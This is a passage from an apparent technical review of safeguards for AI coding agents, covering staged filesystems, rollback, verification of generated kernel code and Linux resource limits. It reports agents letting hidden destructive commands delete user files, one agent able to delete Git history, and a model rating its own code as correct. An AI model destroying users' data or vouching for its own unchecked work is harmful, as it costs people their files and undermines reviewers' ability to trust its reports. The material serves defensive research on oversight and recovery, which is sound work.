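Zhong and colleagues, who drew on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, want users to judge the effects of commands because a command such as `python cleanup.py` reveals little about what it does. A list with the entry "deleted: data-old" is much easier to judge, and users can understand it without knowing any programming.

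### Copy-on-write, overlays and snapshots

Copy-on-write makes changes reversible without duplicating all the data first, which would be slow and take up a lot of space. The original and the copy share the same stored data, and the system duplicates a piece of it only when a program changes that piece. Making the copy is therefore almost instant, however much data there is.

Overlay filesystems use copy-on-write for whole folders. A filesystem is the part of the operating system that organises stored data into files and folders. Linux's OverlayFS places a writable upper layer over a lower layer that it never changes, and shows programs the two merged. When a program edits a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer and edits the copy. When a program deletes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS hides it by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer,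 according to the Linux kernel documentation. Deleting the upper layer undoes all the changes.

OverlayFS handles renaming badly. If an agent renames a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS copies the contents even though they haven't changed. Renaming a folder from the lower layer fails by default, with the error programs normally get when they move something to another disk. `mv` responds by copying the whole folder tree, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

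The upper layer also holds only the combined result of the agent's changes, so if the fifth of twenty commands was a mistake, there is no saved state from just before it. A developer could freeze the upper layer after every command and put a new one on top, but Linux would then have to search a growing stack of layers to find a file.

The filesystems ZFS and Btrfs have snapshots built in, which avoids the stack. But users whose disks have another format would have to move their data first. Snapshots also don't separate the agent's changes from the user's, so rolling a whole filesystem back by two hours removes any document the user wrote in that time, along with what the agent did.

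Git separates changes more carefully, but only for project files that the developer has chosen to track. Developers often tell Git to ignore very large files and files with passwords, so it can't restore those. The agent can also delete the `.git` folder, and the history with it. Some agents save their own copies of files before editing them. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Claude Code's saved versions don't include changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

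For system components, a snapshot of the whole filesystem can still be the best choice. If an agent edits a boot setting in an overlay, the owner can read the changed line, but the setting has no effect until the owner accepts it and restarts. With a snapshot, the owner can try the new setting and, if the machine doesn't start, restore the old state from a rescue disk.

### How YoloFS stages changes

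Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to hold back an agent's changes without the drawbacks of OverlayFS. It runs in the Linux kernel on top of whatever filesystem the machine already uses. Each of the agent's commands sees YoloFS as the entire disk, so it also covers files outside the project. It has three main parts:

- The flat file store is a folder with the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, stored under numbers instead of names.
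- The override tree records where to find the contents of each affected path. They may be in the store or in the real filesystem, possibly under another name, or the path may no longer exist.
- The session journal lists the changes to the override tree in order.

Because the store ignores names, YoloFS can rename a file or folder by changing one entry, without copying anything.

Suppose the laptop has a log called `logs/app.log` and the folder "data-old", which contains `thesis.doc` and `cache.tmp`. The agent makes four changes:

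| Operation | Override tree | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty `logs/app.log` | The path leads to a new, empty file in the store, number 1 | File 1 replaces the real log |
| Write a line to `logs/app.log` | No change; the line goes into file 1 | No entry |
| Delete `data-old/cache.tmp` | The path leads nowhere | `cache.tmp` deleted |
| Rename "data-old" to "archive" | "archive" leads to the real "data-old" folder, without `cache.tmp`; "data-old" leads nowhere | "data-old" renamed to "archive" |

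The agent now sees a folder called "archive" with only the thesis in it. On the real disk, "data-old" still has its name and both files, and the log is still full. When the owner reviews the session, YoloFS replays the journal and lists the net result, which is one changed file, one deleted file and one renamed folder. If the owner commits, YoloFS makes these changes to the real files. If the owner aborts, it empties the store and the journal and leaves the real files as they were. Only the owner can commit, because the kernel rejects commit requests from any program running inside the agent's view of the disk.

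For this task, staging has the same drawback as moving files to the trash, because it frees no space on the laptop until the owner commits. Editing a large file uses more space, since YoloFS copies the whole file before the first change. Committing also ends the protection, so if the agent had deleted "data-old" and the owner had overlooked it in the list, YoloFS couldn't have brought the thesis back.

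YoloFS also lets the agent correct itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal, and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent later edits a file that is already in the store, YoloFS writes a new version and keeps the old one. The agent can "travel" back to any earlier snapshot. Rolling back in ZFS discards everything after the chosen snapshot, but YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the user can still find out what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

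Undo doesn't help with reading, because a password that an agent has read has already reached the model. For such cases, progressive permission lets the user mark files or folders as "ask". When a command tries to open one of them, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. The user can allow or refuse the access just this once, or make the answer a rule for future accesses. If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS refuses the access. A rule on a folder applies to everything inside it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule.

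After a crash, YoloFS can rebuild the agent's view from the journal and the store, which are both on disk. But it restores only files, so if an agent with root access loads a faulty kernel module, deleting the module's file doesn't repair the running kernel. YoloFS also adds about 2,700 lines of C to the kernel, and a bug in them could crash the machine.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents notice damage when they can see it, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. One command was supposed to check the code for style errors but deleted source files. Three commands were readable scripts, five hid the damage behind a chain of other scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS and didn't tell it to look for damage.

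Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program, saw what the program would do and asked the user. GitHub's Copilot also failed 10 times. Google's Gemini failed nine times and didn't manage to run the command in the other two tasks. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its requests didn't mention the hidden effects, so a user could easily have agreed.

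With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage in eight tasks and went back to the previous snapshot. After the style checker deleted two files, Claude said that "this seems unusual for a linting tool". In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage because the changes seemed to fit the job. One script copied the source code to another folder for release and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be a normal part of releasing software. Another replaced the project's settings with default values during an installation. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

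No person reviewed anything in this experiment, so it didn't test whether a reviewer would have caught the damage. A reviewer might miss damage to the settings files, because installations often change settings and only someone who knows the old values would object.

The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small so the agents could more easily inspect the code and find the problem. The failures without YoloFS are more striking as a result, since the agents could have read nearly everything first. But the small size also makes the eight successes less impressive, because two missing files stand out in a project with only a handful. A real build can create thousands of files, and a deletion would be easy to miss in such a long list.

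### What YoloFS and BranchFS cost in speed

Wang and Zheng built BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own copy-on-write branch of the project, and the original becomes read-only while the branches exist. The first branch to succeed commits its changes and the others become invalid, so BranchFS never has to merge two sets of changes. Branches can have branches of their own. BranchFS needs no root privileges because it is an ordinary program that handles file requests through FUSE, a Linux facility for running filesystems outside the kernel.

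BranchFS doesn't require the user to review a change before committing it. Its companion library can commit automatically when an attempt succeeds, for instance when the project's tests pass. A fix that passes every test but deletes the documentation would then replace the original. In the prototype, a link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an edit made through that link presumably can't be undone.

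Zhong and colleagues compared both systems and OverlayFS with ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. They read and wrote a one-gigabyte staged file in small pieces of 4 kilobytes:

| Change in speed compared with ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order, from disk | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Reading in order, data already in memory | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Writing in order | −2% | −15% | −85% |
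| Reading at random, from disk | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Reading at random, data already in memory | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Writing at random | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Another test repeated a developer's work on the Linux kernel, including builds and edits, with a snapshot after each step. YoloFS was as fast as ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS and, in a separate test, couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

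Wang and Zheng's own measurements look very different. BranchFS read at 19% of the normal speed, or at 82% with an option that lets the kernel read unmodified files directly. With that option, it wrote 25% faster than the normal filesystem, because it doesn't wait for data to reach the disk until a branch commits. Their test used larger requests, of 64 kilobytes, which probably explains part of the difference. Every request to a FUSE filesystem has to pass through a separate program, so small requests take much longer for the same amount of data. Each team measured its own system in favourable conditions, but a build involves many small requests, so the two extra minutes are more relevant to programmers than the figures for one large file.

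Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, even with 10,000 files in the project. Committing one megabyte of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng consider these delays acceptable because the model's replies take much longer.

### Restoring files and memory together

Restoring the files isn't enough if a program is still running with data from before the rollback. Suppose an agent loads a table of 1,000 customers into a Python session, removes 200 rows as duplicates and saves the file. The rows turn out to be real customers, so someone restores the file. But the session is still open with only 800 rows in memory, and its next save will delete the 200 customers again. Restoring only the memory creates the opposite mismatch, with 1,000 rows in memory and 800 in the file.

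Many agents avoid this by starting a new process for every command. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when saving only the files is safe. Every action must run in a new process that ends completely before the next action starts, anything later actions need must be in designated folders, and the conversation with the model must be stored outside the sandbox. If the agent has started a background server, for example, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running instead of attempting a restart.

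*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) handles agents that do keep programs running. It saves files and memory at the same moment, after the agent finishes an action and while it waits for the model's next reply. For the files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can freeze the current layer and add a new one without remounting. For the memory, the running process duplicates itself with `fork`, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. This takes little time because the two share memory through copy-on-write. A tool called CRIU also writes the process's state to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox later has to discard the template to free memory.

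To return to an earlier state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches to the old file layers and forks a new process from the template. The new process can't do anything until both its memory and its files are in place.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save, but this doesn't delay the agent, which is waiting for the model anyway. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 from the copy on disk. In the same tests, E2B, a sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. The agents in these tests searched for a bug fix by trying many paths and backtracking, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per task. At those speeds, E2B spends about 40 seconds per task on saving and restoring, while DeltaBox delays the agent by about a twentieth of a second.

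DeltaBox is this fast because it stores only what has changed. On average, 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed between two steps. *Planarian* (2026) also combines a CRIU checkpoint with a snapshot of the files. CRIU forces a complete checkpoint after every restore so that it can't mix up the memory of two processes with the same ID, and Planarian had to work around this precaution.

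Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox to speed up search and model training, not to protect a laptop. It runs inside a Firecracker microVM and restores only the project's files and the agent's processes. Damage elsewhere in the virtual machine remains until someone deletes the machine.

### When undo is worth the delay

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that treats each command as a transaction, which either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. The system runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks those on a list of dangerous commands. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

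Yan reports that the system blocked all 20 attempts at dangerous commands and reversed all 20 failures. But its rule for restoring the copy misses the most worrying cases. Programs report an error when they can't carry out a command, so a command that deletes the wrong folder reports success, and Yan's system then deletes the only copy. For the same reason, it would probably have left the damage in place in most of YoloFS's 11 tasks.

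Yan's stated overhead of 14.5% is also doubtful. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds went into copying the 250-megabyte project, because the prototype doesn't use copy-on-write. At the same rate, copying a laptop's 500 gigabytes before a command would take about an hour.

Yan considers the delay justified because recovering from a destroyed production database costs "essentially infinite" time compared with 1.8 seconds. If this were literally true, an hour's delay before every command would be justified too. The loss is large but finite, so the decision depends on how likely it is. Let p be the probability that a command causes damage that the system would reverse, L the time lost if nobody reverses it, and c the delay per command. The system saves time on average if

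p × L > c

The delay therefore pays off if p is greater than c divided by L. For Yan's 1.82 seconds and a loss of eight hours (28,800 seconds), this is about 1 in 16,000. Other combinations give very different results:

| Delay per command | Loss of 10 minutes | Loss of 8 hours | Loss of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 milliseconds (create a BranchFS branch, commit 1 megabyte) | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 3 billion |
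| 1.82 seconds (copy 250 megabytes) | 1 in 330 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1 hour (copy 500 gigabytes) | Never worth it | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2,000 |

The last column could represent a thesis that took a year to write and has no backup. Yan's conclusion is right for such a file, since hardly anyone would trust an agent to make fewer than one serious mistake in four million commands. When Git can restore the file in ten minutes, the same delay is worthwhile only if at least one command in 330 does damage. A backup therefore weakens the case for slow methods of undo, but copy-on-write adds so little delay that it is worth using almost regardless.

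Nobody can estimate p from public reports of damage, because they leave out the commands that did no harm. p also counts only damage that the system would reverse. If only one harmful command in ten returns an error, harmful commands must be ten times as common to justify the delay from Yan's system, about 1 in 1,600 for a loss of eight hours.

With YoloFS, the user's time matters more than the computer's. If reviewing the changes takes five minutes per session, the reviews are worthwhile only if they prevent an eight-hour loss in at least one session in 96. The user would otherwise have spent some of that time answering approval prompts. The review could also be shorter if it began with files from before the session that the agent changed or deleted, since the thousands of new files from a build don't overwrite or delete the user's work.

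## What a passed check leaves unproved

Restoring a disk snapshot can recover damaged files but can't reverse a kernel crash, so code that runs inside the kernel needs most of its protection before it loads. Engineers disagree about how much a check at that point achieves. Supporters rely on the eBPF verifier because it screens out memory errors and endless loops regardless of who wrote the program. Critics reply that a component can harm a machine in other ways, that the verifier has bugs, and that it rejects many safe programs.

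### Five claims about one scheduler

People who call a generated scheduler "safe" or "verified" may mean any of five things:

| Claim | What it means for a scheduler | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | It reads and writes only permitted memory | The eBPF verifier, or a language that rules out invalid pointers |
| Termination | Each of its functions ends | The verifier, or a timer that stops a function that runs too long |
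| Fairness | Every waiting task gets a turn within a stated time | A proof about the queueing rule, with assumptions about the workload |
| Correct function | It follows the policy the engineer asked for | Comparison with a specification |
| Good performance | The machine does its work fast enough | Measurement on realistic workloads |

A scheduler that always picks the longest job can meet the first two claims and fail the third. Suppose a 1-millisecond job and a 10-millisecond job are waiting for a machine's only processor. The long job runs first. If another 10-millisecond job arrives every 10 milliseconds, a longer job is always ready when the processor becomes free, and the short job never runs. If the long jobs arrive every 12 milliseconds instead, the processor has 2 milliseconds to spare after each one, and the short job runs after a wait of 10 milliseconds.

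The program is the same in both cases. Its function for choosing a task searches a list of limited length, reads only valid entries and returns, so the verifier can accept it. Whether the short job starves depends on when other jobs arrive, and the verifier has no information about arrival times.

An engineer could add a rule that any task that has waited longer than a time T goes first, starting with the one that has waited longest. Let q be the longest turn a task can take, and n the largest number of tasks that are running or ready at once. No task then waits longer than

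T + (n − 1) × q

because once a task is overdue, each of the other tasks can have at most one turn before it. With T at 100 milliseconds, q at 10 and n at 50, the limit is 590 milliseconds. This is a fairness claim that someone could prove. But the proof would rely on there never being more than 50 tasks, and a person would still have to decide whether 590 milliseconds is acceptable. It would be fine for a batch job and irritating for a keyboard.

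Performance needs separate evidence too. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs that pass the verifier may still perform poorly, as PolicySmith's slowest congestion-control candidates did.

### Safe programs rejected, unsafe programs accepted

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax*, searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects for changes that developers had made to get a program past the verifier. They found 72, and confirmed that the original program was safe every time. Their table of workarounds adds up to 74, presumably because it includes two further cases from research systems:

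| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Changed the source so that the compiler would produce acceptable code | 22 |
| Restructured the program to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard function | 1 |

One of the research systems, BMC, speeds up Memcached by answering some requests inside the kernel. It should have needed two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven to stay within the limits that applied at the time. Even then, they had to restrict how much data it could handle, because a loop over a packet's contents created too many paths for the verifier to follow.

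In Cilium, a networking project, the compiler copied the address of a packet with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the program's attempt to read memory through it. The developers solved this by writing the step in assembly language, which the compiler leaves alone. Another Cilium program had to avoid a valid memory access because of a verifier bug that kernel developers had already fixed, but not in every version of Linux that Cilium supports.

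Developers can't look up in advance which programs the verifier will accept. Solleza and colleagues quote Linux's documentation, which says the only way to find out is to try loading the program. The verifier's error messages can also be hard to trace to a line of source code, because it examines compiled instructions.

These rejections matter less for generated code than for code written by people, because a model can rewrite a program quickly. In the PolicySmith trial, about half of the rejected candidates passed once the model had seen the error messages. But working around a rejection can make the code worse. BMC's seven programs have to pass information to one another through shared tables, which slows them down and would give a model more chances to make mistakes.

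Jia and colleagues collected only cases in which the verifier had rejected safe programs, so their figures don't show how often this happens. The figures also don't show how many crashes the verifier prevented in the same projects.

Accepting an unsafe program is a worse error, since the kernel then runs it with full privileges. In one such case, recorded as CVE-2020-8835, the verifier in Linux 5.5 miscalculated the possible range of some 32-bit values, so a program could pass and then read or write kernel memory outside its limits. Researchers have since used a tool called Agni to prove properties of the verifier's range analysis, which reduces the risk of similar errors but covers only one part of the verifier.

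The kernel functions that eBPF programs call are another weak point. The verifier checks the calls but not the functions themselves, which are ordinary kernel code. If one of them has a bug, a program that passes verification can still trigger a crash.

### Safe Rust instead of a verifier

Jia and colleagues propose doing without the verifier. Their system, Rax (later renamed Rex), accepts kernel extensions written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Rust lets programmers switch off some of these protections in code marked "unsafe", which Rax forbids in extensions. The extensions reach the kernel through a library that wraps eBPF's existing functions in safe Rust.

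The compiler can't guarantee everything, so Rax adds three protections while the extension runs:

- If a Rust check fails, for example because the program uses an array index that is out of range, Rax stops the extension and releases any locks or memory it holds.
- Rax checks how much of the kernel's small stack the extension uses.
- A watchdog timer stops an extension that runs too long.

For example, the eBPF verifier has to analyse every path through BMC's packet loop in advance, whereas a Rust program can check each index as it reads the packet. Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC in Rust and report that the code became simpler.

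The Rax paper reports that Rax extensions perform as well as eBPF extensions. Rax's developers measured this themselves, but it is plausible, since a comparison before a memory access takes very little time. The more important drawback is that the kernel's safety comes to depend on the Rust compiler. The eBPF verifier inspects the finished program on the machine that will run it. With Rax, a compiler bug could let an unsafe extension through, and someone has to make sure that the code being loaded came from the approved compiler.

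Supporters of the verifier can also object that runtime checks may catch problems late. A rejected eBPF program never starts, so the developer learns of the problem before anyone depends on the program. A Rax extension may fail a runtime check weeks after it goes into use. Stopping a packet counter may not matter, but stopping a scheduler is safe only if another one takes over. If a model can repair most rejected programs for a few cents, the inconvenience that led Jia and colleagues to drop the verifier is a weaker reason to drop it for generated code.

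Solleza and colleagues propose keeping the verifier but writing programs in small, task-specific languages whose compilers produce only eBPF code that passes it. The compiler's developers would first write a minimal kernel program for each basic operation, such as reading the time of a system call, and test each one against the verifier. Everything else could run in an ordinary process outside the kernel. The compiler could then move more of the work into the kernel for speed, and fall back on the minimal version if the verifier rejected the result.

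This is close to Vulcan's approach, which uses a restricted language called Anvil. Solleza and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Their prototype handles queries about system activity, and they discuss scheduling but didn't build a scheduler.

Neither proposal addresses starvation. Rax is designed to provide the same safety properties as eBPF, so a longest-job-first scheduler written in safe Rust could keep a short job waiting just as long as one written in eBPF.

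### Proving code against a specification

Checking for fairness or correct function requires a specification, a precise description of what the code should do. People have proved entire kernels correct against specifications. Hyperkernel, a research kernel with 50 system calls, comes with an automatic proof system that uses the theorem prover Z3. According to *OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the proof system shows that the code of each system call behaves as a detailed specification requires, and that this specification respects general rules about the whole system. One rule is that a process's recorded number of children must equal the number of processes that name it as their parent.

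Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test, but it takes a lot of work. According to Li and colleagues, the proof for the small seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, and writing its specification took seven person-months.

Models might reduce this effort, so OSVBench tests whether they can write the detailed specifications. Each of its 245 tasks gives a model an English description of a system call, code for the call that may contain bugs, and examples of finished specifications. To grade an answer, Li and colleagues run the prover on several versions of the kernel with known faults. The answer counts as correct only if the prover gives the same results with it as with a specification written by experts.

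The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, got 55.1% of its specifications right on the first attempt. Another 23.7% didn't run, which is easy to notice. The remaining 21.2% are more worrying because they ran but gave wrong verdicts. An engineer without the expert version for comparison might have trusted them.

The models also did worse when the code was faulty. Doubao succeeded in 63.3% of the tasks with correct code but only 40.7% of those with a buffer overflow, even though the English description was correct in both. Perhaps the model copied some of the code's behaviour into the specification. A proof would then show only that the code matches a specification partly copied from it.

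Even a successful proof doesn't guarantee a correct kernel, because the general rules may contain errors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. All 12 models are now old, and current ones would probably score much higher, but higher scores wouldn't remove this problem.

### Tests and a model's judgement

Two newer systems use specifications without proofs. In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have agents write operating system code from structured English specifications, which state what must hold before and after each operation, what each module can expect from others, and which locks protect shared data. They tested this approach on xv6, a small teaching operating system. An agent and a developer first derived about 8,000 lines of specification from the existing code. Another agent then wrote 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. The resulting system booted in an emulator and passed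 all 70 of xv6's functional tests.

The tests show that the modules work together, but they cover only the behaviour that xv6's developers chose to test. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 compare each generated module with the original. It rated all 259 modules equivalent, both when GPT-5.4 had written them and when Qwen3.6-Plus had. These ratings are a model's judgement, and in the first case GPT-5.4 was rating its own code. xv6's source code is public, so it may also have been in the models' training data.

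The trial on Linux is harder and more informative. Zhang and colleagues selected 11 recent bug fixes and compared OSFoundry with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5 for both. OSFoundry solved nine and Codex five. A fix counted as correct if it passed a test written for the task or, where no test existed, if a model judged it equivalent to the developers' own fix.

One of OSFoundry's two failures shows how code can be memory-safe and still wrong. NTFS, a Windows filesystem, stores lists of entries, each with a fixed header followed immediately by a name. Each entry also records where its name starts, and the task was to reject entries where this position is wrong. OSFoundry's patch checked only that the position lay inside the entry. If the header is 32 bytes long and a damaged entry gives the position as 40, the patched code would accept the entry and read the name from the wrong place, while staying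 within permitted memory.

In the other failure, the specification stated the right goal but left out how readers and writers of a shared table had to coordinate. OSFoundry followed that specification, so checking the code against it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, start from finished code instead. A model works out what each function should do, mainly from the way other functions use it. In their example, a function in a C compiler written by Claude Code failed to recognise the keyword `nullptr`. A model that derived the specification from that function alone described the fault as intended behaviour, but the specification was correct when the model looked at the functions that call it.

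FM-Agent then has the model reason through each function in small steps and flag where the result doesn't match the specification. Because the model can be wrong, FM-Agent tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers each suspected bug, and reports only the bugs it can trigger.

FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four systems written by coding agents. Of these, 23 were in the kernel of VibeOS, an operating system that Claude Code wrote from scratch. Four of the 23 could corrupt memory or overflow the stack, and two caused infinite loops. The other 17 included wrong results from system calls and a network function that always failed if its time limit was under 10 milliseconds. Most of these 17 don't appear to involve the kinds of error the eBPF verifier looks for, although the proportion also depends on which bugs FM-Agent is good at finding.

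FM-Agent can't establish that no bugs remain, as Ding and colleagues say. It handles only sequential code, which is a serious limitation for kernels, where several processors often work on the same data. When a system has no established equivalent to compare with, FM-Agent checks test results against the specification the model wrote. A mistake in that specification could therefore lead FM-Agent to confirm correct behaviour as a bug.

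| | OSVBench | OSFoundry | FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | People write the general rules, a model the details | A model with a developer for xv6; a model alone for the Linux tasks | A model |
| How the code is checked | Machine-checked proof | Tests and a model's judgement | A model's reasoning, then a test that triggers the bug |
| Main result | The best model wrote 55.1% of specifications correctly | 70 of 70 tests passed; 9 of 11 Linux bugs fixed | 23 bugs in a generated kernel |
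| What can still be wrong | The specification or the assumptions | Anything the tests don't cover and the model overlooks | Bugs that the model doesn't suspect or can't trigger |

### The CrowdStrike outage

A wrong assumption in a checker caused one of the largest computer failures on record, though no generated code was involved. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a data file that defined what the software should look for. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automatic validator, but it crashed the Windows machines that loaded it, and many crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected.

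According to CrowdStrike's August 2024 root cause analysis, the validator checked the file as if the software would supply 21 input values to compare with it, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list.

Critics of checking can cite this case because the validator worked as written, but its assumptions about the software were wrong. Supporters can reply that it checked the data file, not the kernel code that read it. The eBPF verifier would have rejected that code unless it could prove the read stayed within the list, and safe Rust would have stopped the component at the out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike added a bounds check afterwards. The outage therefore supports checking memory safety in kernel code, but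 it also shows the risk of relying on any validator when nobody has compared its assumptions with the program.

### How Linux handles generated patches

Code that becomes part of Linux itself goes through human review. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Linux 6.15 included a patch written entirely by a model. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, reviewed and tested it before submitting it under his name. He said models were good at small, well-defined tasks but couldn't write a new device driver. This has changed quickly, and OSFoundry has since added a driver for a virtual graphics card to its version of xv6.

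The patch surprised other developers, including the maintainer who had accepted it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that some feared a flood of patches that their submitters didn't understand. David Hildenbrand worried that contributors would simply pass his questions on to the model. Al Viro wanted every patch, whatever its origin, to have somebody behind it who could answer questions about it.

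The rules that followed, in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, require the human submitter to review all generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not sign off. If an assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to reproduce it, then write a fix, build it and test it. It must disclose in the report any step it couldn't complete, because maintainers were losing too much time on unverified reports. The assistant must never send anything itself.

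The rules on labelling are less settled. The policy released with Linux 7.0 called for a tag on patches written with AI help, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags. A later version of the policy has the shorter tag, but the version on the kernel's documentation site mentions no tag.

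Making someone responsible gives that person a reason to check the code carefully, but it doesn't help them find a subtle locking error. Reviewers also have limited time. Levin said that maintaining the stable versions of Linux already meant looking through about 100 patches a day. The rules cover only contributions to Linux, so an engineer who has a model write a scheduler and loads it on a company server doesn't have to show it to any maintainer.

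A separate agent can do some of the work of reading the code. In one of OSFoundry's Linux tasks, the code had to keep data in memory while one operation was still using it and another might be trying to delete it. The first version didn't account for the deletion running twice. A separate reviewing agent found the missing case by tracing every path through the data's lifetime, and the corrected version passed. Codex had made the same mistake and, without a separate reviewer, kept it. This is a single example, but it suggests a fresh review is worthwhile even when the reviewer uses the same model as the author.

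### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could have several models write thousands of kernel extensions, run all those that pass the verifier on disposable machines under changing workloads, and count crashes, memory corruption, starvation, wrong results and slowdowns separately. If the accepted schedulers never crashed the kernel and the watchdog ended every case of starvation in time, the verifier and the watchdog would be enough to protect the host, and only quality problems would remain. Frequent crashes would support the critics.

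If none of N independent programs crashes the kernel, the true crash rate is below about 3 / N with 95% confidence. PolicySmith's 82 accepted programs would be too few, because even if none crashed the kernel, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. With 3,000 programs, the limit would be 0.1%. These limits apply to real use only if the tested programs and workloads resemble those that people will use.

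Researchers could compare eBPF with Rax by having the same models write the same extensions for both, then counting the harmful programs each system lets through and the harmless ones it rejects or stops. They should also insert known faults, including a scheduler that starves tasks only under one pattern of arrivals. A useful test of specifications would have one team write the requirements, have models turn them into formal specifications, and give a second team code that violates the requirements. The share of violations that the proof misses would show how far a proof based on a generated specification can be trusted.

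## Whether resource limits should kill a program or slow it down

The eBPF verifier doesn't check a test suite that an agent starts from its shell, and the test suite can use up all the memory on the machine without breaking any rule. Linux can cap what such a program uses, but engineers disagree about what should happen when it reaches the cap. Killing the program frees its memory immediately but loses its work. Slowing it down preserves the work, but the program keeps the memory it already holds.

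### What Linux can limit

Linux sets most of these limits through cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that any process it starts begins in the same one, so a script can't get around a limit by starting more processes. Cgroups form a tree. No limit applies by default, but once someone sets one on a group, it also covers all the groups below it.

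A group has two memory limits. If it exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel delays its processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. The kernel can drop cached file contents, which it can read again later, or move data to swap, which is disk space used as extra memory. It never kills a process for exceeding `memory.high`, and in extreme cases usage can keep growing past the limit. Heo therefore recommends `memory.high` where another program monitors the group and can either grant more memory or end the task.

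The hard limit is `memory.max`. If a group reaches it and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, its out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in that group and leaves other groups alone. With `memory.oom.group` set, it ends all of the group's processes together, so no half-working program remains.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Starvation it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | The kernel delays the group and reclaims its memory | One group temporarily crowding others out of memory |
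| `memory.max` | The kernel kills a process in the group, or the whole group | The machine running out of memory |
| `cpu.max` | The group waits for its next share of processor time | Other programs getting too few turns on the processor |
| `pids.max` | The group can't start any more processes | The system running out of process numbers |
| `io.max` | The kernel delays reads and writes | Other programs waiting for a busy disk |
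| Disk quota | Writing more data fails | A full disk |
| Time limit | The harness ends the command | A stuck command holding memory indefinitely |

A program that exceeds its limit on processor time should be slowed down rather than killed, because the processor is free again as soon as the program is paused. A group of processes with a quota of 50 milliseconds in every 100 can keep half a processor busy, and it waits for the next 100-millisecond period once it has used its quota.

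The process limit stops fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves. An agent can write one by accident, such as a script that calls itself. A memory limit may not help, because a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers before it fills the memory.

Cgroups limit how fast a program writes to the disk but not how much space it fills. Disk quotas limit space, usually for each user account. An agent running under the user's account shares the user's quota, so it needs its own account with a quota, or a virtual disk of fixed size, to keep it from filling the user's space.

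A time limit stops a command that waits forever for a reply, which a processor quota would not affect because the command uses almost no processor time. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) capped each benchmark task at two hours.

An administrator can also pause every process in a group by writing to `cgroup.freeze`, or end them all by writing to `cgroup.kill`, which also ends any that start while the kill is under way. A frozen group stays paused until someone resumes it, and it uses no processor time but still occupies memory.

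### How much memory agents use

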